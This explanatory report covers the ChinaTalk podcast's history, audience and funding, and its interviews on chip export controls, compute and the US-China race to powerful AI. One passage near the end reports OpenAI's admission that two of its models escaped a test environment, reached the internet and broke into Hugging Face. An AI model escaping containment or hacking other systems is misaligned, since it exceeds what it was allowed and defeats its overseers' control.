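# ChinaTalk's podcast conversations on AGI, frontier AI labs and AI policy

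## What is ChinaTalk, who listens to it and who has paid for it?

ChinaTalk is a podcast, newsletter and small think tank that covers China, emerging technology and American policy. Jordan Schneider, who has a history degree from Yale and a master's in economics from Peking University, started it as a student in Beijing and still runs it. Its early episodes dealt mostly with Chinese business, politics and trade. Since 2023, and far more often since the start of 2025, Schneider has also interviewed people who build the most powerful AI systems, people who study the chips those systems need, and people who fear that humans could lose control of the systems. These interviews appear on the same feed as episodes on tariffs and on purges in the Chinese army.

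### A student project in Beijing

In 2017 Schneider was tired of his job at Bridgewater, a hedge fund. He applied for every fellowship he could find that would send him to Asia, he said in 2026 on Sebastian Mallaby's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, an episode of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He won a place at the Yenching Academy, a fully funded master's programme at Peking University, and started the show in his dormitory under the name ChinaEconTalk. He also wrote a newsletter of the same name. It carried weekly translations of popular technology articles from the messaging app WeChat, according to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Schneider later wrote that he ran into the limits on debate in China himself when he had to revise his thesis heavily, even though the material he had to change, on technology regulation, was hardly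 controversial.

Schneider spent three years in China and has been back in the United States since the pandemic. He has worked for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the consultancy Eurasia Group and the research firm Rhodium Group, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Jordan Schneider*. He had renamed the podcast ChinaTalk by 2020, and it remained a side project until 2023, his first year on it full time. In *ChinaTalk 2023 in Perspective*, he counted 80 episodes and 145 newsletters for that year. The first full-time analyst joined in 2024. ChinaTalk now lists a team of five: Schneider, managing editor Lily Ottinger, analysts Aqib Zakaria and Quinn Ennis, and Irene Zhang, who writes about AI in China.

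### The vocabulary of the AI episodes

Guests on the AI episodes assume listeners know a few terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Guests set that threshold differently, so two forecasts of AGI may be about different things. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their makers and users intend. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

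To train a model, a lab runs huge amounts of data through its chips and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them has in effect stolen it, and a company that posts them online (an "open-weight" release) has given it away. Running a finished model to produce answers is called inference. Compute means the chips and data centres needed for both training and inference. Schneider pointed out to Mallaby that training a model takes much less compute than delivering it to customers at scale. This matters for China, because a country short of chips might build an excellent model and still struggle to serve it to many people.

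Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and sometimes AI models to foreign buyers. The rules that matter most on ChinaTalk date from 7 October 2022 and cut China off from the best chips and the tools to make them. Within four days, Schneider had trade lawyer Kevin Wolf on the show to explain them. In ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, which covers 2025, Schneider ranked those controls seventh among the 25 biggest events in US-China relations this century, two places above the attacks of 11 September 2001.

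### How AI came into the programme

The podcast covered AI early on, as a Chinese subject. When Sinica, an established China podcast, took ChinaEconTalk into its network, Schneider's guest for the introductory episode was Jeffrey Ding, a Rhodes scholar who translates Chinese writing on AI. According to Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the ChinaEconTalk Podcast*, they discussed how China compared with other countries, how its technology companies fitted into government targets, and what AI might do for its army and police. Schneider's 2020 episode *AI Basic Research in China and the U.S.*, with Zach Arnold and Ashwin Acharya, covered how much the Chinese state spends on AI research and how America might strengthen its own AI workforce. He recorded it in late February, and Lawfare lists it alongside dispatches on the coronavirus from Nanjing and Nepal. In both conversations AI is something that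 states fund and deploy, and the published descriptions mention neither AGI nor alignment.

The questions changed after ChatGPT. In a 2023 episode, "AI Beyond OpenAI", Schneider asked the newsletter writer Matt Lynley and Danny Crichton of the investment firm Lux Capital which other companies mattered and how open and closed models related to each other. He also asked when researchers would "lose the reins to government", which assumes that AI could become important enough for governments to want control of it. In the same period he interviewed Lennart Heim and Chris Miller about computing power. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then took him back in November 2023, ChinaTalk released an emergency episode on the affair and what it meant for the US and China, according to LanguaTalk's *ChinaTalk*.

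ChinaTalk came to AI safety through diplomacy. Matt Clifford had prepared Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit on behalf of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. His interview of 12 March 2024, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford on China, AI Safety, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), ran to 134 minutes. In the text version, *Matt Clifford*, ChinaTalk asked whether the world was ready for social change on the scale of the Reformation. It also promised readers "surprising commonalities" in China's perspectives on AI safety, so even people who cared only about relations with Beijing had a reason to listen to the interview.

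Even so, AGI was a marginal theme that year. ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* for 2024 lists well over a hundred newsletter headlines, many of them about AI: Chinese chatbots and their censors, power for data centres, smuggled chips, AI boyfriends. None contains the words "AGI" or "alignment", and only one contains "safety" ("Where's China's AI Safety Institute?"). Headlines are a crude measure, but the coverage changed sharply in the following months. Schneider (2025), in *Top AI Stories of 2024/2025 + How to Train a Model*, opened the year on 3 January with Nathan Lambert, who trained models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier. ChinaTalk had already published two long pieces on DeepSeek, when few people outside the field knew the name. China and the frontier labs were now part of the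 same story, and Lawfare's list for the following weeks includes a DeepSeek discussion, followed by an episode with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then a panel of chip analysts and an emergency episode with AGI in its title.

### Formats

The show consists mainly of long interviews. ChinaTalk also publishes many of them as edited transcripts in its newsletter, so a good part of the audience probably reads the interviews instead of listening. It records emergency episodes within days of a news event, with less preparation than for the long interviews. ChinaTalk made ten of these in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and most dealt with tariffs and export controls.

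ChinaTalk also runs looser episodes with regular panels. In *Overfit*, Schneider began a series in mid-2025 with Lambert and the technology writer Jasmine Sun. It opened with AI's effect on the media and Lambert's argument that he needed only $100 million to take on DeepSeek. The three also appear together under the name ModelTalk. In *ModelTalk*, a 55-minute episode from 12 June 2026, Schneider (2026) joined them and a guest, Ethan Ding, to discuss Anthropic's new Claude Fable model, whether AI makes anyone more productive, and advice for graduates. ChinaTalk has similar panels on defence and chips. The panels suit people who follow the field week by week, but newcomers will get more from the interviews, where Schneider has a reason to make guests start with the basics.

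Many episodes also appear on Lawfare, a site about law and national security that works in cooperation with the Brookings Institution. This gives the show a second outlet among national-security readers, and perhaps some added credibility. Lawfare calls Schneider a contributor but states on its *ChinaTalk* page that it "exercises no editorial control over this podcast".

### Who listens

ChinaTalk's latest figure for its audience, from August 2026, is 75,000. At the end of 2025 it had 65,000 newsletter subscribers, 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Episodes drew 10,000 to 15,000 listens each across the podcast and YouTube, and the show had a million downloads that year, which is consistent with its output of about a hundred episodes. All these figures are ChinaTalk's own, and "audience" can be counted in different ways. Schneider's 2023 funding application, Manifund's *Support for Deep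 Coverage of China and AI*, mentions an audience of over 35,000 in one place and 26,000 subscribers in another. Still, 75,000 is a large audience for a team of five. Schneider estimates that the big Washington think tanks have around 200,000 email subscribers each, after two decades of building their lists.

Who is in the audience matters more than how large it is, but the evidence on it is weaker. ChinaTalk says its audience includes thousands of senior officials and business leaders, among them "key leadership in the White House", career staff at every relevant US agency and senior congressional aides. It also claims more than a thousand journalists, with over two hundred active subscribers at the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, and says half of the podcast's listeners are outside the United States. These claims may well be true, but they come from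 a pitch to advertisers, where ChinaTalk had every reason to put them strongly, and it offers no survey to support them.

The best outside testimony comes from Joel Becker, who in 2023 was deciding whether to give Schneider money through Manifund, a site where donors discuss small grants in public. Schneider had offered to show funders a private list of officials he had briefed over the previous year. Becker called the list "indeed impressive", and two people whose judgement he trusted, one of them a China specialist, favoured the grant. But Becker was a long-time fan, his endorsement is three years old, and when he later added money he noted that he had become "more bearish". The endorsement is still evidence of access, though it doesn't establish influence. Becker also asked Schneider to name policy wins or career changes that would not have happened without ChinaTalk. Schneider replied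 that he would rather not answer many of the questions in public.

ChinaTalk points out that Irene Zhang reported on the sale of advanced chips over Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, a full year before the *Wall Street Journal* covered the retail smuggling trade. That is a sign of quality, though it doesn't show that the newspaper got the story from her. After Schneider wrote an essay urging philanthropists to pay for more China expertise, he posted a reply from a veteran CIA analyst of China, who liked the proposals but put "drastically lower probabilities" than Schneider did on philanthropy changing either government's policy. The analyst thought that material interests and ideology drive such decisions, and that better analysis rarely changes them. If that is right, even having many officials as readers would be weak evidence that ChinaTalk influences policy.

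### Who pays

The first grant on record came in March 2019 from Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's programme for promising individuals. Marginal Revolution's *The third cohort of Emergent Ventures recipients* (2019) gives the grant's purpose as "explaining the rise of Chinese tech and its global ramifications," with no mention of AI safety.

In his 2023 Manifund application, Schneider reported a budget of $35,000 a year from subscriptions and occasional advertisements, with no outside funding. He asked for $150,000 to cover China and AI safety, including $85,000 for a fellow who would be, to his knowledge, the only researcher in the English-speaking world working solely on that combination. He called alignment work "our best approach" to the catastrophic risks of AGI. Donors gave about $37,500 over the next year or so, a quarter of what he had requested. Becker, though keen on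 the project, suspected that Schneider was testing which project would be easiest to fund, so the talk of alignment may reflect the donors he was addressing as much as his own priorities.

ChinaTalk still kept receiving money from people worried about AI. In early 2025 it credited its first two full-time hires to advertisers and to donors including Emergent Ventures, Schmidt Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. It now lists seven past grant-makers: Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the Andrew Marshall Foundation, the think tank CSIS, Anthropic and the US-Japan Foundation. Corporate sponsors have included the AI companies Cognition and ElevenLabs, and ChinaTalk offers advertisers co-created content and paid interviews "where the fit is right".

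The list of grant-makers gives no dates or purposes, but ChinaTalk has explained a recent grant from Coefficient Giving elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and its *Request for Proposals* said it expected to increase its spending on AI governance in 2026. In August 2026 ChinaTalk announced a new grant from Coefficient Giving, of undisclosed size, for hiring researchers and running two contests. One offers $50,000 in prizes for ideas about China and AI. The other, ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, asks for tests of how far leaders can trust AI models on strategic questions, such as whether the Iranian government would survive another two years of pressure. ChinaTalk said in its review of 2025 that it accepts only unrestricted funding, meaning that donors do not commission particular work. The new grant could still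 be unrestricted, since a general grant can pay for contests, but its terms are not public.

Anthropic is the delicate case because it has both funded the show and supplied guests. ChinaTalk gives no date, sum or purpose for the company's grant, and no public record of them has been found, so it is unclear whether the money arrived before or after Amodei's interview in early 2025. The thanks ChinaTalk published around that time don't name Anthropic, but they end with "and others". Anthropic is also indirectly tied to the show through Hubinger, who works there, and through Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit concerned with existential risk that invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry. Anthropic has a commercial stake in rules on chips and AI safety, and the readers ChinaTalk prizes most write those rules.

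Schneider is willing to criticize the labs. The title of the June 2026 ModelTalk episode includes the words "Nathan's pissed" right after the name of Anthropic's model. Schneider told Mallaby that the model makers accept that regulation is coming, as long as it doesn't keep them and their first thousand employees from making nine-figure fortunes. This is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't show whom he would have invited, or what he would have asked them, if Anthropic had never given him money. Without a date for the grant, nobody can compare how the show treated the company before and after it.

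## Why do the show's guests put so much weight on computing power?

Much of ChinaTalk's case that chips matter comes from three interviews with Lennart Heim and Chris Miller, recorded between February 2023 and August 2025. Heim is an electrical engineer who moved into policy, first at the Centre for the Governance of AI and later at the think tank RAND. Miller wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. Their argument was at first about training models and later, as the technology changed, about how many people could use a trained model.

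### The input that nobody can copy

The 2023 interview started from the "AI triad", the idea that AI systems need data, algorithms and compute. In ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101*, Heim said that he and his colleagues had measured the computation behind leading machine-learning systems and found that it had doubled every six months for ten years. Under Moore's law, a long-running trend in chipmaking, the number of transistors on a chip doubles only every two years.

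A quantity that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. Moore's law accounts for a factor of 2. The labs had to find the other factor of 8 by spending more and by using chips better designed for AI. Better design helped a great deal, and Heim said specialised chips could be 10 to 100 times as efficient as general-purpose processors, even without smaller transistors. But new designs are hard to find, so much of the growth has to come from spending. Heim estimated that training PaLM, a Google language model, cost $9 million to $14 million. If spending alone had to provide the 8-fold increase every two years, the cost of a $10 million training run would rise to $5 billion in six years. Heim did not expect such growth to last, and doubted that America would spend 1 per cent of its GDP on training one model.

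He cautioned that experts had not settled which input mattered most, and said that in image recognition better algorithms had contributed as much as extra compute. The political case for focusing on chips is that they are easier to control than data or software. In the second half of the conversation, published as *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Heim pointed out that a hacker can copy a dataset or a program while the owner still has it. Nobody can download a chip, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. The best chips also come from very few factories, above all those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so governments can apply controls there.

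Schneider objected that smugglers get cocaine into every country. Miller answered that cocaine goes to a million consumers, while the chips end up in perhaps a hundred data centres, which are large enough to see from space. Miller and Heim were both more worried about legal ways round the rules. Heim asked why a Chinese company without good chips wouldn't rent them over the internet or set up an offshore entity. Miller added that Alibaba's data centres outside China could still buy restricted chips.

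Heim also made an early case against releasing the most powerful models openly. The US government was planning to give academics and small companies access to computing power, and he wanted it to consider "structured access", in which researchers send queries to a model on someone else's servers and the weights stay there. Heim was a lifelong fan of open source and did not think the models of 2023 were a big danger. But he worried about misuse of later ones, and thought the researcher who trained a model should not be the one to decide whether to release it. Chinese labs have since released many of their best models openly.

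### What changes when models think for longer

By the start of 2025, labs had found that a model often gives better answers when it uses more computing power on each one (test-time compute). In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim explained that if a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, the chips are busy ten times as long and can't serve other users. Schneider concluded that this strengthened the case for export controls.

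Miller asked whether the case for the controls had changed. Controls on training could target particular dangerous uses, but a limit on running models holds back productivity in general. Heim agreed that the reasoning had changed, and said that discussion of the controls in 2022 had hardly mentioned frontier AI.

DeepSeek was already close to OpenAI by then, but Heim gave two reasons not to conclude that the controls had failed. First, the original rules were badly written. Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed within the limits and worked about as well as the banned ones, and the US government took a year to respond. DeepSeek had reportedly also bought 20,000 good chips earlier. Second, controls take time to work. A leading training run then used about 20,000 chips, which a determined buyer could still find. The controls would matter more when a run needed millions of chips, or when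 millions of people wanted to use the finished model.

Heim then traced the effects of a chip shortage. A lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and learns less about how to use the chips it has. It might serve 1 million users instead of 10 million, so it collects less data and revenue and can afford fewer chips for its next model. As AI systems take over research work, a lab with ten times the compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees.

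This chain has weak points. Heim himself said that state subsidies could replace some of the lost revenue. Miller mentioned that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in America, which is odd for a country supposed to be short of them. It could mean China had enough chips, or few companies there wanted to use them.

Theft is a larger problem for the argument. A lab may need tens of thousands of chips to train a model, but a thief only has to copy the weights, a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Heim thought American labs were in the worst possible position because they had stopped publishing their methods, so other American researchers learned less from them, but they still had only the security of ordinary companies. Research ideas as useful as a great many extra chips could also leak through conversations at San Francisco parties.

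Schneider replied that strict secrecy would damage the research culture that had produced those ideas. Labs recruit worldwide, including from China, and requiring security clearances would exclude many of those people. Classified projects also split researchers into groups that can't compare experiments. The Manhattan Project had isolated its scientists in the desert, and he did not think OpenAI or Anthropic could work like that. Heim accepted much of this and proposed tighter security around each company but openness within it, starting with cheap measures. Schneider doubted that any organisation could keep all its secrets from China indefinitely. If he is right, a lead in algorithms is temporary, but the controls would still have some effect because a thief would need chips to run the stolen model for many users.

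### DeepSeek and the case that controls had failed

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 brought the dispute to a much wider audience. Some commentators concluded that export controls didn't matter, because a Chinese company had built an excellent model on a modest budget. Within days, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025) presented a reply from Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years in policy research and preparation for AGI.

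Brundage's best evidence was a statement by DeepSeek's chief executive that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Brundage added that if scarcity were an advantage, America should take chips away from its own companies. Even if someone built the best possible reasoning model and shrunk it as far as it would go, he argued, a country would still want to run many copies at once, some on cyber defence, some on cancer and some on homework. People would want more than one John von Neumann, and more than a minute of Einstein's time. On this argument, the chip controls would still matter if Chinese and American models were equally good.

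His view was that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive". He granted that the controls had probably pushed DeepSeek to become efficient sooner, and he was unsure whether they had made China invest more in its own chipmaking. That uncertainty matters because a Chinese chip industry, built partly in response to the controls, could make up the loss ten years later. DeepSeek's wish for more chips is strong evidence that the controls were hurting it in 2025, but we can't infer much from it about that later outcome.

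### The H20 dispute

The third interview with Heim and Miller, in August 2025, was about the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip for China to comply with American limits on calculating speed. The Trump administration banned it in April 2025, then reversed the ban that summer and agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Trump, who had asked for 20 per cent, called the chip obsolete.

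Heim disagreed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. The H20 is about seven times slower at calculation than Nvidia's H100, so it is a poor chip for training. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, at 4 terabytes a second, and memory speed matters most when a model is producing answers. The H20 had become more useful since its launch, as models that reason for longer became more common.

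Schneider and Miller set out the arguments for selling Nvidia chips to China. Chinese developers would stay dependent on Nvidia's software, and Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for its progress. The technology writer Ben Thompson had also argued that China would be less likely to invade Taiwan if it could buy chips made there. Schneider guessed that chips would rank about twelfth among a Chinese leader's considerations before a war.

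Heim thought the number of chips sold to China mattered most. Huawei would make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to American officials, while the US side would produce around 10 million. If Nvidia sold China a million H20s, as some projected, that would be five times Huawei's output. A sale of a few thousand would have bothered him far less. He didn't believe sales would make China give up on its own chips, which it regards as an existential priority, and he noted that Volkswagen's long success in China had not stopped the carmaker BYD. If Washington wanted money and influence, it could let Chinese companies rent chips in American-run data centres, where the provider can cut them off.

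Heim conceded that the H20 sales would do little harm if AI turned out not to be decisive within four or five years, because by then the chip would be hopelessly out of date. So part of the quarrel over the H20 is about how soon very powerful AI will arrive, and Heim called his own view on that "pretty uncertain".

### Nvidia's counterargument

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that export controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Heim's account partly supports him. Heim said Chinese technology companies were buying Huawei chips as insurance because they could not tell when Washington would cut them off again. Without the controls, they would have had less reason to buy them.

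Washington then relaxed its policy further. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would approve sales of the H200, a stronger chip, to vetted Chinese customers (Kuo, *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s*, 2025). In January 2026, the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). By then, though, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. The agency's report, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), described Huawei and other local companies overtaking Nvidia.

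Nvidia's loss of market share in China is the result Huang had warned of. Heim had also predicted it, but for a different reason. He said in 2025 that Intel was still free to sell ordinary processors in China but was losing ground anyway, because Beijing told government offices to buy domestic ones. We can't know what would have happened without export controls, so the lost market share isn't enough to tell which of them is right. It would help to know whether Huawei is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. If it can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out adds little to its sales today, though the promise of a protected market may still attract investment.

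EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang repeated the point about a protected market for Huawei in December 2026, the week he testified to a Senate committee. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also wants controls in order to gain time for safety work, opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

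### How overseas subsidiaries may have bought restricted chips

The loophole Miller noticed in 2023 came back in a new form. Chris McGuire worked on chip policy in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He explained the problem to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, an episode mainly about the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

McGuire said that since late 2023, American rules had required a licence for sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence for almost every country. This made the older clause about Chinese companies look redundant, so officials deleted it. The Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but it didn't restore the old clause. Some companies read the regulations literally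 and concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, issued guidance that such subsidiaries do need a licence.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms McGuire's sequence of events but not his legal conclusion. BIS maintains that the 2023 requirement applied throughout and that it was only answering questions. Trade lawyers took a position between the two. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) called the problem an "ambiguity" left by the retreat from the diffusion rule. BIS also allowed legitimate data centre operators to keep using chips they already had, which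 suggests it thought some purchases had gone through.

Nobody has established how many chips were shipped through the loophole. McGuire had heard rumours of shipments but didn't know their size, and the government had no count because the buyers had not applied for licences. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips. If that is right, the loophole supplied about as many chips as Huawei's estimated output for 2025, or more. McGuire also warned that a front company in a third country could still have TSMC make advanced chips for a Chinese client, because the government was not enforcing a rule that required TSMC to check who was behind an order.

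### Ten to one in chips, three months in models

In July 2026 Schneider told Mallaby that the rest of the world had 10 or 12 times as much computing power as China. He expected the ratio to stay between 10 and 13 for five years, because one can count the factories and the machines in them. This is ChinaTalk's own calculation, and he did not go through the inputs. It compares China with everyone else, so America's advantage alone must be smaller. Heim's figures for 2025 imply a ratio of 50 to 1, but he counted chips made in a single year, whereas Schneider included the computing power that China can get from abroad.

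The gap in model quality has meanwhile shrunk. Schneider put the American lead at 18 months when ChatGPT appeared, then nine, then twelve, and about six by July 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. The lag was 93 days on 3 December 2026, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights a month before.

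Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public scores may therefore overstate open models' abilities. Raschka's method also leaves out the stronger models that American labs haven't released.

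Still, Kimi is serious evidence against the weight Heim puts on chips. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it cost half as much per token (a fragment of text) as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Claude's 58 on a widely used index. Around the start of 2025, Heim had suggested that the gap might widen again as training runs grew, but on public scores it has not. Nathan Lambert, a regular on ChinaTalk's model panels, called it "surprising" that the difference in compute had not given closed models a growing margin, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*.

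The two measures can diverge because Raschka's compares the best single model on each side, while the compute ratio describes how much work each side can get out of its models. A lab has to build its best model only once, and it can learn from published methods or train on a rival's answers. The computing power needed to catch up also falls over time. Heim gave the example of a task that once took 500 hours of chip time and now takes 100. But if two countries had the same model and one had 12 times the chips, that country could run 12 times as many copies. Schneider told Mallaby that even if a future Kimi equalled the best Claude, China's Ministry of State Security would have at most a tenth of the chips to use for hacking.

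America's lead in computing power does less to help its labs as businesses. Once Moonshot has released its weights, an American company can run Kimi on an American cloud, and China's shortage of chips doesn't affect that customer. American labs could then start to lose users, and with them the revenue that, in Heim's account, pays for the next model. So far they still earn far more than their Chinese competitors. Schneider recalled that Chinese model companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax had earned something like $150 million in a year, a "joke" beside OpenAI and Anthropic, though he attributed this partly to the difficulty of selling any software in China.

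## Can the US and China avoid a dangerous race to AGI?

Heim and Miller cared mostly about how much AI each country could run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted chip controls partly because he thought they could allow more time to make AI safe. He told ChinaTalk this in February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. Listeners had reason to be wary, because Anthropic stands to gain if Chinese competitors are short of chips, and it has at some point given ChinaTalk a grant. Some parts of his argument now look weak in light of later events.

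Amodei prefers to talk about "very powerful AI". He means something like a country of 10 million people in a data centre, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. Whoever had that would gain a great deal of economic and military power.

### Why Amodei wanted a two-year lead

Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls when people worried about AI safety, Amodei included, had warned for years against racing. Amodei said he still feared a race, especially a close one. If the two countries are evenly matched, he argued, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither will want to stop for safety work. He agreed with opponents of American AI laws that China will jump ahead if the US slows down alone, calling their argument "absolutely correct".

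A dangerous race is easier to avoid among American companies, because one law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Even the threat of a law helps, since a company that behaves well voluntarily makes the careless ones a target for regulators. No authority can bind the US and China in the same way. Amodei thought the two countries should still negotiate, and that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, which would be worth having, but he expected them to race by default. Schneider said the only hopeful precedent he could find was Xi Jinping's decision to care about climate change, but he acknowledged that it was a weak one because making a lot of solar panels brings no military advantage.

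So Amodei looked for a way to widen America's lead over China. Speeding up would do that but leave less time to be careful, whereas export controls would do it by holding China back. If the US were two years ahead, he said, it could spend perhaps six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be in front. He offered this as a guess and admitted that it "may be futile". In the long run he wanted international rules that included China, with America negotiating from strength. In the meantime, Chinese customers could use American models over the internet for purposes such as developing drugs, while the provider blocked work on weapons.

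The plan depends on timing. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. If very powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2040, the same policy could leave America facing a mature Chinese chip industry just when its lead was supposed to matter.

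Amodei found the arguments for catastrophic danger good enough to worry him and to justify research, but nowhere near good enough to persuade two rival superpowers to give up the technology, even temporarily. He told people who want a pause that their "number one task" should be to produce evidence strong enough to do so. He expected to learn a lot over the following year to 18 months.

That period ended in August 2026. A month earlier, Mallaby and Schneider had discussed OpenAI's admission that two of its models had got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. This is evidence that a leading lab can lose control of its models, but it falls well short of the convincing demonstration of imminent danger to civilisation that Amodei thought might move both governments. Waiting for such a demonstration is also uncomfortable, because the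 most persuasive one would be a disaster.

### Could American labs keep their lead secret?

Schneider reminded Amodei that he had once said a state would succeed in stealing model weights if it made that its top priority. Amodei replied that protecting the best models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which were getting better at cybersecurity. His argument required defences against states, but Anthropic's own security was then at the second level of its scale, strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company. The third level covers theft by capable criminals, and only the fourth and fifth cover theft by states.

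Schneider doubted that Washington could supply them, since it had failed to protect the emails of its own commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He then asked how much a Chinese lab could do with stolen weights. Amodei answered that question but did not address Washington's competence. Running a stolen model would be easy, he said, but using it to build the next one would be much harder, because its makers had tuned it to their own machines. That would limit the damage, but his answer also implies that a single theft could wipe out the lead until the next model arrives.

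Schneider, who had noticed how much Mandarin he heard at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, also asked why a Chinese researcher in the West would want to work for Amodei after hearing all this. Amodei said that he objected to authoritarian government anywhere, that his whole view would be different if China had liberalised, and that Anthropic welcomed talent from everywhere. He thought conversations between researchers were the most likely route to cooperation, and he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, but his first hope was that its engineers would come and work in America. Even a Chinese researcher who agreed with everything Amodei said about governments might notice that his policy would hold back every lab in China.

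### Six months out of how many?

In Amodei's example, the US has a 24-month lead, spends six months on safety work, and is still 18 months ahead. He told Schneider that a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible, so this was his best case. Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put public American models about three to six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A six-month pause would use up a six-month lead, and if the lead were three months, it would leave the US three months behind. If the US used only a quarter of its lead, as in Amodei's example, it would have between three and six weeks for safety work.

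These estimates probably understate the American lead, because they compare only publicly available models. American labs have stronger ones that they keep back or give to a few users, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April 2026. At least one Chinese lab holds back much less. Zixuan Li of Z.ai told ChinaTalk, in an interview that also ran as The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*, that his company releases a model within several hours of finishing its training. Outsiders can't measure the gap between unreleased models. But for the American lead to be back at two years, American labs would need unreleased models 18 to 21 months ahead of their public ones, and that would be very hard to keep secret.

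The calculation also leaves out the possibility that Chinese labs might slow down during an American pause. If they make some of their progress by training on the answers of American models, a pause would leave them with less to copy, so waiting six months would shrink the American lead by less than six months.

The small gap also doesn't clearly show how well export controls work. Amodei told ChinaTalk that America should ban Nvidia's H20 chip, but the Trump administration banned it for only a few months. With no controls at all, China might have caught up completely. But Amodei needs a lead measured in time, and America's large advantage in chips hasn't produced a long one. The years he called critical have begun with at most a quarter of the lead he was aiming for, at least among public models.

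Schneider suggested another use for a short lead, telling Mallaby that better American models could find and repair software flaws before Chinese models became good enough to exploit them. This seems more realistic with a lead of a few months, but it requires getting the next American model sooner, which conflicts with a pause. Mallaby thought a government should go "slow and safely everywhere or slow and safely nowhere". If America alone slows down, the threat from Chinese models grows without any improvement in its own defences. He also pointed out that some threats can't be patched, since nobody can harden people in a shopping mall against a bioweapon. And repairing software doesn't show whether America's own systems are safe, which is what Amodei wanted six months to find out.

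### Do export controls make the race worse?

A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power is unlikely to accept being two years behind. Amodei wants to make the race safer, but his policy may intensify it by leading that government to spend more, steal more and take more risks to catch up.

DeepSeek offers some support for this objection. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, from August 2026, draws on leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang used phrases like "historic mission" when describing how China would break the foreign hold on its hardware. He also said that DeepSeek buys Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, since it can get some "noncompliant chips" elsewhere. American pressure seems to have given Liang, whose main interest is research, a national purpose.

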